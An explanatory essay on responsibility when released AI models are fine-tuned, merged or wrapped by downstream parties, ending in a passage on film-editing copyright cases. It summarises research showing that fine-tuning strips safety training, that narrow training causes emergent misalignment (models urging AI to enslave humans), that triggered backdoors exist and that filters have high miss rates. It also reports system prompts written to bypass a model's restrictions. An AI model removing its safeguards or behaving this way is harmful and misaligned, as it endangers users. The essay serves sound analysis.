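# Who Answers for an AI Model's Behavior After Others Modify or Wrap It

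## What it means to modify or wrap a released model

Modifying and wrapping are two ways to change how an AI model behaves after its original developer, the organization that trained it, has released it. A modifier retrains the model, producing an altered copy. An integrator builds a product around the model and can leave the model itself unchanged, adding instructions, filters, documents or tools. Both practices are routine. A hospital, a bank and a games studio may run the same released model and get different behavior from it. If one of those products does harm, several parties contributed to the result. Which of them must answer for it depends on who changed what and on what "answer for" means.

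### Weights, and how people reach them

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a plan for calculating with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates outputs. Software turns the user's text into numbers, passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed after release. Eight billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk.

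Most people never handle such a file. They send text to a company's computers and get text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that may include processing before the model, one or more models, and more processing afterwards. A customer who gets a refusal therefore cannot tell whether it came from the weights or a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a scale of access that runs from models outsiders cannot use at all, through apps and programming interfaces (APIs), to services that let customers fine-tune a model they cannot download. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, are more open still, because anyone can download and run them. A fully open release would also include the training data and code, although people often call open-weight models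 "open source" without them.

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor and limit use, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back afterward. A host can also roll out a fix to all its customers at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

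### Changes that leave the weights alone

The lightest change is to the model's input. An integrator writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before every conversation and that users usually do not see. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, notes that a business hosting the models can let its customers attach such an instruction to every prompt from their users, and that careless handling of this feature could let those customers get around the models' guardrails. Integrators can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next fragment of text.

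In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents that the integrator has chosen and copies the passages most relevant to a question into the prompt. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that endangers workers because it relies on outdated manuals. The fault in that example is in the documents, and the model's weights may have nothing wrong with them.

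A filter is a separate program that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or rewrites them. Some filters are lists of banned words, and others are models themselves. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) mentions one such model, Llama Guard, which Meta offers to developers for screening content in their own applications. A filter like that has its own weights, but adding or removing it doesn't change the main model.

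Of the ways to extend a model without retraining it, agent software goes furthest. It treats some of the model's output as commands, carries them out, feeds the results back in as new text, and continues until the task is finished. A model that is harmless in a chat window can therefore be destructive when agent software gives it a password, even though its weights are the same. Dries Buytaert (2026) observes in *Responsibility follows control* that a model inside a coding agent can generate a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the agent's tools and permissions and on the access that the computer, network and database allow.

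### Changes that produce new weights

Fine-tuning starts from the released weights and continues training on new examples, which shifts the model's outputs toward the ones the modifier wants. The cheap way to do it produces an adapter, a small file of weight changes. The usual method comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. Take one of the model's tables of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The method freezes W and trains two thin tables beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a table of the same shape as W, so the software can calculate with

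W′ = W + BA

in place of W. If r is 8, then B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the original table. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports sizes for a whole model. Four adapters for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with r between 4 and 32, came to between 4.5 million and 36 million numbers, or at most 0.39 percent of the total.

An adapter can stay in a separate file that users load on top of the base model and unload again. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes how to serve thousands of adapters at once, and by then people had already made hundreds of thousands of them. The modifier can instead add the adapter's update BA to the base weights W once and save the result, which leaves no separate file to unload. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) notes that this merged file has exactly the same dimensions as the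 original and runs just as fast. Either way, the model computes with changed weights, though a separate adapter leaves the base file untouched.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. The training data may be sample answers, or ratings that people or other models give to the model's outputs. Training all the weights needs much more memory than changing only some of them, and *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) calls it impractical on typical hardware for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. Whoever fine-tunes the model can also damage the original developer's safety training without meaning to.

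Merging combines the work of several modifiers. Someone subtracts the base weights from each fine-tuned copy to isolate each modifier's changes, then adds a mixture of those changes back to the base. The same arithmetic works for adapters. A merged model can contain changes from three or four modifiers, none of whom tested the merged version.

In distillation, a developer trains another model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of the original. Hacker and Holweg place it at the far end of their scale of customization. It fits the scale awkwardly because distillation carries over the original's behavior without changing its weights or needing to copy any of them.

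This ordering ranks changes by how far the result departs from the released file, not by how much they affect users. A paragraph of instructions can affect users more than a training run does.

### Model and system

Engineers and lawmakers need to distinguish a model from the system built around it, but existing definitions often blur the two. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found this after screening 896 academic papers and reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture that specifies how to calculate with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and anything else the builder has connected. By these definitions, a system prompt, a temperature setting and a document collection are outside the model, while an adapter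 is part of it because it consists of trained parameters and is of no use by itself. Filters are harder to classify because some of them also contain trained parameters.

Commercial products seldom separate a model from its wrapper, since companies usually ship weights, prompts and filters together and call the whole bundle a model. Sun and colleagues hold that bundling these components does not change them. That is sound as engineering, but it leaves open what recipients may expect of the bundle.

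In September 2025, a Chinese court sentenced the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. The app was connected to a foreign language model, and the court found that its makers had written and edited system prompts to bypass that model's moral restrictions. *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (Ziniu News 紫牛新闻, 2026) reports that the app had more than 24,000 paying users. Examiners sampled 12,495 conversation segments from 150 of them and judged 3,618 obscene. According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the ability to produce sexual content belonged to the model and that their app only gave users access to it. The court instead based its decision on the prompts, the safety settings and the design of the app.

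Liu Siwei (刘思维, 2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, reports that prosecutors charged AlienChat's two makers with disseminating obscene material, a charge that suits people who pass on what something else has made. The trial court instead convicted them of producing it. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court ruled that they had done both and left their sentences unchanged. The case shows that people can go to prison over a wrapper, but it is a poor guide to how courts would treat integrators who mean no harm, because the trial court found that AlienChat's makers had set out to get the explicit content.

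### Five roles and five ways of answering

Hosts and users also matter, along with the original developer, the modifier and the integrator. A host either stores model files for others to download, as Hugging Face does, or runs models on its own computers and rents out access, as Amazon does with Bedrock. A user is whoever types the questions. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that one actor can fill several of these roles, and the roles bring different powers. A host that runs a model can watch how people use it, much as an integrator can. A host that only stores files mostly controls what it displays about a model's origin, how it checks uploads and who may download them.

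Buytaert concludes from this that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. But the effects of different parties' choices can be impossible to separate. Hacker and Holweg treat every output as a joint product of the developer and the customizer. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, go further and argue that nobody can cleanly determine who caused which part of a fine-tuned or integrated model's behavior. If they are right, knowing who controlled each choice is not enough to establish who caused the harm.

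Answering for a model's behavior can mean several things. A party may have to compensate someone who was hurt, or carry out regulatory duties, such as testing and documentation, that apply whether or not any harm occurs. It may have to keep a contract, such as a license that forbids certain uses or a service agreement that promises certain safeguards. Or it may simply have its name on the result and take the credit and the embarrassment. Moral blame differs from all of these because it depends on what someone knew, intended and could have prevented. The state formally assigned blame in the AlienChat convictions.

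Suppose a hardware store offers a shopping assistant that a contractor built on a downloaded model. The assistant tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the customer mixes them and is injured. A court might order the store to pay. The original developer might still have to explain to a regulator how it tested the model, a duty it had before the store existed. The contractor may have broken a promise to the store to check all answers about product safety. Newspapers would name the store because the assistant carries its name. The person most to blame could be a manager at the contractor who saw the wrong answer during testing and launched the assistant anyway.

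Contracts can shift some of these burdens between parties. Sun and colleagues see no harm in that as long as each obligation ends up with an identifiable party. The party that pays may also not be the one at fault. Wang and colleagues describe product liability as making every party in the chain of commerce liable to the injured person and leaving those parties to settle afterwards who finally pays.

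### Four cases

Four invented cases illustrate these distinctions. In each, the original developer has released an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model for general conversation. The developer trained the model to urge anyone who talks about suicide to contact a crisis line. It also published, with the weights, a separate output filter that replaces replies encouraging self-harm, and recommended that everyone run it. The model then ends up in a counseling chatbot, where mistakes do more harm than in a birthday poem, a contrast borrowed from Hacker and Holweg.

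In case A, a clinic fine-tunes a released model on transcripts of its own counseling sessions so that the replies sound like its staff. The clinic keeps the developer's filter running and offers the chatbot to patients under its own name.

In case B, a clinic doesn't change the model's weights. It writes a system prompt that describes how a supportive counselor should reply, and adds its own output filter to remove any mention of medication doses. The developer's filter stays on.

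In case C, a hobbyist trains an adapter that makes the model a warmer and more agreeable listener and posts it for free in a public repository. The hobbyist never runs a chatbot for anyone. Users download the base model and the adapter and load both on their own computers.

In case D, a hosting company runs the original weights on its own machines, sells access to them, and lists the model under its original name. The company drops the developer's filter because it slows every reply. A small firm builds a counseling app on this service.

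| Case | Do the weights change? | Modifier | Integrator | Who runs the model | Developer's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Clinic | Clinic | Clinic | On |
| B | No | None | Clinic | Clinic | On, plus the clinic's own |
| C | Yes, through an adapter | Hobbyist | Each user | Each user | Each user decides |
| D | No | None | App firm | Hosting company | Off |

In all four cases, a user then writes about wanting to die, and the reply treats this as a reasonable wish and doesn't say where to find help. Where a filter is running, the reply gets past it. In case D, nobody yet knows whether the missing filter would have stopped the reply.

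## How fine-tuning and wrappers change behavior, and how the cause is traced

An investigator can learn little from a single bad reply by a counseling chatbot, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. Investigators therefore give the same prompts to two versions of a system that differ in one respect and compare how often each produces harmful answers. Most of the evidence on fine-tuning and wrappers comes from such comparisons, and Hacker and Holweg have proposed using one to decide whose change caused a fault.

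### Safety training lost by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two models with safety training, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on widely used public datasets. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

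| Model | Fine-tuning data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The rate rose in all five tests, even though these datasets are meant to make models more useful. It rose far more when the same researchers deliberately tried to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, from 1.8 percent to as high as 91.8 percent.

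A careful modifier can limit the accidental damage. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8 percent to 19.7 percent at best, still more than three times its starting rate. For Llama-2, training settings more aggressive than the official recommendations generally made the damage worse. Answers about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning deteriorated more consistently than others, so a clinic that fine-tunes a model and then tests only its medical answers could miss most of the change.

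Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. They did not settle which explanation is right, and the two models they studied are now old.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each task paired a user's request for help with code with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended, to 20 percent of a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI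 enslave humans, and others gave violent advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanations with control experiments. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment either. The researchers conclude that the intent implied by the examples matters, as well as their content. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits the controls well.

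The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached a rate of about 50 percent in GPT-4.1. Other groups have produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, at rates of up to 40 percent. Most of these datasets were at least partly synthetic. One group that used incorrect material written by people also found broad misalignment, but the affected models also tended to be incoherent. The percentages come from questions chosen to reveal the problem, so they don't predict how often customers would encounter it.

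Standard safety tests could easily miss emergent misalignment, so a modifier could pass them all and release a model with this fault. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, the kind Qi and colleagues used. They also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to format them like code, even when they had shown no problem with ordinary questions.

Training data can pass inspection and still make a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. Besides applying their usual checks, they discarded every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A modifier who trains on data from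 somebody else's model, whether bought or generated in-house, may therefore import a fault that inspecting the data would not reveal, and the finished product would not show who made that other model.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A model's original developer cannot test every fine-tune that others will make, but it can try to estimate the worst one. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained harmful versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The company assumed a technically skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

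One version's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while it kept its scores on general benchmarks. The team trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could use a web browser. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity version hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level hacking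 puzzles was within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless it got hints. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High.

This was a better test than measuring how often the released model refuses, since an attacker would remove refusals first. Wallace and colleagues describe its limits. They used a small amount of training data and basic tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further. They did not retrain the competing open models in the same way, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with models already available, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

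OpenAI removed its own model's refusals in these tests, so it could foresee that someone else might do the same. But the tests were about catastrophic misuse by a skilled attacker, and they reveal little about a clinic that accidentally damages a model's crisis responses.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If later training can strip out a model's refusals, a developer can try to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it and a modifier has nothing to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known study of this approach for open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with that study, reports that such filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons and helped them resist harmful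 retraining. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

OpenAI had a less encouraging result after cutting several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half. To test whether this helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in that way. After refusals were trained out of both models, they did about equally well on biology questions, so halving the data had no substantial effect. Perhaps the remaining half was still enough to learn from, but a single comparison between two models that differ in other ways cannot establish that.

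Casper and colleagues conclude from the results so far that filtering training data seems to work when developers remove whole fields of science or engineering. It does not seem to work for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. The counseling chatbot's failure is one of these general tendencies. A model does not need specialist knowledge to agree with someone that dying would be reasonable, so no plausible filter on the training data would have prevented that reply.

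No one has a permanent way to protect a model's safeguards from fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the process laborious. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### The same weights in different wrappers

Wrappers can change results just as sharply. The clearest recent example concerns ability rather than safety. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, connects each model to the puzzles through a harness. This software controls which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can see. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026)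 explains that the perfect score required a harness adapted to the provider's models.

The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, shows how much the harness can matter. It scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The adapted run was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000. OpenAI had already run into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes that model's low scores to a harness that discarded its reasoning and dropped older text as the conversation grew.

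The score reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* depended on both the model and the harness. The headline credits only the harness, but a harness with a weak model in it would not solve the puzzles. This matters for responsibility because a developer's finding that a model cannot do something dangerous may hold only for the harness used in the test. An integrator with better software may be able to make the same model do it without changing the weights.

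Wrappers seem to have a smaller average effect on safety, but the effect varies widely. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of agent software. One had the model alternate between reasoning and action, and another used several agents. Both lowered measured safety by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

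Much of that drop may come from how the tests work. When the map-reduce software split up multiple-choice questions, it often left out the answer options, and the model answered as if the questions were open-ended. Changing the format alone, from multiple-choice to open-ended or the reverse, shifted safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. Gringras therefore describes these as changes in measured safety, not in a model's actual safety.

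The differences between models are harder to dismiss. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce software made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. An integrator therefore can't assume that a wrapper that improves one model will improve another. Gringras concludes that people need to test each combination of model and wrapper separately, and this evidence supports that conclusion. However, Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and wants an independent team to repeat the work.

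Even a system prompt has a measurable effect. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with four different system prompts before any fine-tuning, and its harmfulness rate ranged from 0 to 5.5 percent depending on the prompt.

### What filters catch and miss

Good measurements of filters are surprisingly scarce, given how many products depend on them. Qi and colleagues tested three widely available filters on 100 harmful instructions and the 100 matching harmful answers.

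| Filter | Instructions flagged | Answers flagged | Answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 17% | 21% | 79% |
| Perspective API | 4% | 17% | 83% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% | 73% |

GPT-4, working as a judge, flagged all 100 examples. A capable model can evidently filter much better than these tools, though it costs more to run. But none of the filters, including GPT-4, flagged a different set of training examples that contained nothing openly harmful and still undermined the safety of models trained on them. The tools date from 2023 and were tested on training data, not replies to real users, so the figures should not be applied to current filters. They do show that a court or regulator learns very little from the claim "we had a filter" until someone measures what that filter misses.

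Activation steering, another kind of run-time fix, can repair a model only partly. It leaves the weights alone and adjusts the numbers passing through the model's layers while it runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the model's misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering it toward honesty lowered them to 24.2 percent with one method and 20.8 percent with another, so roughly half the damage remained. Yet the steered model scored 79.4 or 74.6 percent on a separate honesty test, compared with 56.3 percent for the original, so someone who looked only at that test would have thought the repair was complete.

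Filters and steering sit outside a model's weights, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially switch them off, as Casper and colleagues point out. The hosting company in case D, for example, needed no expertise to remove the developer's filter.

### Rerunning the base model

Hacker and Holweg propose tracing faults in modified models by keeping an unmodified copy of the base model. When a modified version produces something harmful, investigators run the same tests on both and compare the results. If the base model does not produce the harmful output to a statistically significant extent, the modification must be the cause. If it does, the fault lies with the original developer. Where the modifier made an existing problem worse, both may have contributed. Liability law then determines what each party owes the victim.

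Their example is a chatbot that an insurer uses to decide who qualifies for car insurance, and it turns out to discriminate. If the base model discriminates in the same way, the original developer is responsible. If only the fine-tuned version does, the problem must be in the insurer's training data.

Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference copies of their models to make such comparisons possible. Storing the copies is feasible because a model takes up gigabytes or at most terabytes. They also propose a new legal presumption against developers who deposit nothing. A repository like this would help most with closed models, which outsiders cannot rerun without the developer's cooperation. Anyone who saved the original file of an open-weight model can make the comparison themselves.

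The proposal is sensible, and investigators should run the comparison whenever they can. Its reliance on statistical significance needs care, though, because significance depends on the number of tests, and a developer could clear itself by running too few. If a base model gives a harmful answer 2 percent of the time, there is a 36 percent chance of seeing none in 50 attempts. It takes about 150 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

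The choice of prompts matters as much as the number. Qi and colleagues trained a model to behave harmfully when a request included a hidden trigger of a few words. It gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of requests without the trigger and 63.3 percent of requests with it. A comparison that left out the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong. Investigators should start from the conversation that went wrong, using the same settings and wrapper, and then vary it.

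It can also be hard to decide what counts as unmodified, as the four counseling cases show. In case A, investigators would swap the clinic's fine-tuned weights for the originals. In case B they would remove the clinic's system prompt and extra filter, and in case C they would unload the hobbyist's adapter. In case D the hosting company already runs the original weights, so rerunning them produces the bad reply just as often, which suggests that the developer is responsible. But the hosting company removed a filter that the developer had supplied, and investigators need to run the weights with that filter on to find out whether removing it mattered. The test gives a fair result in case D only if "the unmodified model" means everything the developer recommended, not just the weights.

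A clean result for the base model also does not prove that it contributed nothing. Training on insecure code affected some base models far more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity that each evaluation question produced in models before narrow fine-tuning. From that activity, they could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Something in the original model helped determine where the later failures appeared, even though the original had not failed. Hacker and Holweg's test would assign all of this to the modifier. That may well be fair, since the modifier chose the training data and could have tested the outcome, but it is a decision about responsibility, because the comparison cannot prove that the modifier was the only cause.

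### Dividing the cause between a fine-tune and a filter

When two changes act together, their separate effects may not have a single correct size. Take case A, where the clinic fine-tuned the model and kept the developer's filter on. Suppose investigators put a large set of messages from distressed users to four versions of the chatbot and find these invented rates of harmful answers:

| | Without filter | With filter |
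|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 9% | 4% |

The clinic's patients used the version at the bottom right, which fails 4 percent of the time. The bare base model fails 2 percent of the time, so the two changes together added 2 percentage points. The fine-tune's share of that increase depends on which change investigators introduce first.

If they fine-tune first, the rate rises from 2 to 9 percent, and the filter then lowers it to 4. By this calculation, the fine-tune added 7 points and the filter removed 5. If they add the filter first, the rate falls from 2 to 1 percent, and the fine-tune then raises it to 4. By this calculation, the fine-tune added only 3 points and the filter removed only 1. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the filter has more to catch after fine-tuning.

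One way out is to average the two orders:

Fine-tune: (7 + 3) / 2 = +5 points

Filter: (−5 − 1) / 2 = −3 points

The shares add up to the observed change of +2. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It works for any number of changes, but the number of versions to test grows quickly. Three changes can come in six orders and require testing eight versions, while five changes can come in 120 orders and require testing 32.

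The averaged figures are less objective than they look, because they depend on how the change is measured and which starting point is chosen. If we compare ratios instead of differences, the fine-tune made harmful answers 4.5 times as common without the filter and 4 times as common with it, and most of the disagreement between the two orders disappears. The developer recommended that everyone run its filter, so the clinic arguably started with a product that failed 1 percent of the time. From that starting point, the fine-tune accounts for the whole increase, which is 3 points rather than 5.

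More importantly, the arithmetic is not enough to settle who is to blame. It doesn't show whether the developer warned that fine-tuning can weaken safety training, or whether the clinic tested the finished chatbot before offering it to patients. It also doesn't show whether the clinic could have prevented the damage in an afternoon or had already taken every reasonable precaution. The filter's −3 doesn't entitle the developer to less blame, since a filter that lets through 4 harmful answers in every 100 may still be a poor one for people in danger.

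The rates also don't explain what happened to a particular patient. The base model with the filter fails on 1 message in 100, and the clinic's version fails on 4. If the fine-tune added failures without preventing any, about a quarter of the clinic's harmful replies would have happened anyway. Rerunning the patient's conversation many times on both versions would give a better estimate of whether the fine-tune caused the harmful reply in that case, but the result would still be a probability.

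The differences also have to be large enough to detect. By the usual statistical standards, investigators need roughly 165 messages per version to have a good chance of telling a 2 percent failure rate from a 9 percent one, and more than 1,100 to tell 2 percent from 4 percent. A large developer can easily run that many tests, but an injured patient's lawyer may not be able to, especially if experts have to read every reply.

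### Finding out which base model it was

A rerun is useless if investigators pick the wrong base model, and a modifier may not disclose which one it used. An adapter's base model is usually easy to identify, because the adapter works properly only with the model it was trained for and its download page normally names that model. A merged copy's base model can be harder to identify, because the maker can give the copy any name.

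Investigators who have a model's weights can test a suspected parent by subtracting the parent's weights from them. If the model was made by merging an adapter into its true parent, subtracting the parent's W from the merged W + BA leaves only BA. However large BA is, it has at most r independent rows, so a matrix with 4,096 rows might have only 8 independent ones. Subtracting an unrelated model leaves no such pattern. Rounding blurs the pattern slightly, and full fine-tuning may not produce it at all, but fully fine-tuned weights usually differ from the true parent's by only a small amount relative to the weights themselves.

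Often investigators can only send questions to a product and read the replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a method for such cases. It works because fine-tuning usually changes a model only to a limited extent, so the fine-tuned copy still answers many prompts as its parent would. The investigator counts how often the suspect's outputs match those of the possible parent, then how often they match those of each of a group of unrelated control models. If the possible parent matches significantly more often than the closest-matching control, the suspect probably descends from it.

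The controls are essential because no fixed level of agreement proves that one model was derived from another. A 20 percent match might be strong evidence of a heavily retrained copy, or it might be a coincidence between two models that answer simple questions in similar ways. A match within the range of the controls is inconclusive, so it does not clear the modifier.

Wrappers make tracing harder. *Stemma* (2026) points out that tests which depend on particular responses can become unreliable when someone changes the prompt, the deployment or the model itself, as integrators and modifiers routinely do. Its own method sorts each output, regardless of wording, into one of a fixed number of decisions and compares which inputs lead to which decision. Fine-tuned copies tend to inherit this pattern. *Stemma* reports that this method separated related from unrelated models better and more consistently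 than earlier methods across several model families, kinds of adaptation and deployment settings.

Even an accurate test can mislead investigators who use it to search for a model's parent. A test that wrongly reports a match 1 percent of the time will produce about two false matches when tried against 200 unrelated models. It is safer to use it to check a parent that other evidence already suggests. A test may also mistake a sibling for the parent if the real parent is not among the candidates, because two fine-tunes of the same base model resemble each other. Merged models complicate the search because they have several parents. A distilled model may be mistaken for a fine-tuned copy of its source.

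Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries. If the clinic in case A had unknowingly started from someone else's fine-tuned model, a lineage test might identify the original base model but miss the intermediate one, where the fault began.

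## Film filters, edited copies and game add-ons in copyright law

Decades before language models could be downloaded, film studios and game makers were suing people who altered their products. Some defendants sold edited copies, while others sold products that ran alongside an unaltered original and changed what appeared on the screen. Courts were often more lenient with the second group. The distinction between edited copies and filters comes largely from these cases, and it may or may not suit AI models.

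American copyright law gives owners specific exclusive rights, not general control over their works. With some exceptions, only the owner may reproduce a work in copies, distribute copies to the public, perform the work publicly or prepare derivative works. A derivative work is one "based upon one or more preexisting works," such as a translation, a film version or an abridgment. A copy is a physical object that holds the work, such as a disc or a hard drive, and lawyers call a work "fixed" once it is stored in one. If two companies show viewers the same cuts to a film but only one makes a new copy, that company may be the only one that infringes.

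### Two ways to clean up a film

In June 2000 CleanFlicks, a company in Utah, began editing the sex, nudity, profanity and gory violence out of Hollywood films. It bypassed the copy protection on an ordinary DVD and copied the whole film to a computer. Its editors deleted scenes, covered dialogue with background noise and hid parts of the picture behind fog or a black bar. The company then burned the edited film onto new discs, which it sold and rented under its own trademark. For every edited disc, CleanFlicks or its customer bought an original.

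In *Clean Flicks of Colorado, LLC v. Steven Soderbergh* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado held that CleanFlicks and a similar company, Family Flix, had infringed the studios' right to reproduce their films. It also held that both companies and two other sellers had infringed the studios' right to distribute the films. Buying one original for each edited disc did not excuse the infringement, because the edited discs were still new copies.

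The companies pleaded fair use, a defense that excuses some unlicensed uses after a court weighs their purpose, how much they take and their effect on the market. They said they were criticizing the content of Hollywood films and that their business increased the studios' disc sales. Judge Richard Matsch rejected the defense because they had added nothing new and had copied nearly entire films for profit. Whether to offer a family version was, in his words, "a question of what audience the copyright owner wants to reach." He declined to weigh the social value of cleaner films, which he considered a matter for Congress. The studios had not asked for money. Matsch ordered the companies to stop the business and hand over their edited copies for destruction within five business days.

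The studios lost one claim, that the edited films were derivative works. Matsch rejected it because merely deleting material did not transform the films. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, since the statutory definition he quoted includes abridgments, and a film with scenes cut out looks a lot like one. Still, CleanFlicks lost for copying and distributing the films, and the case did not establish that an edited version is a derivative work.

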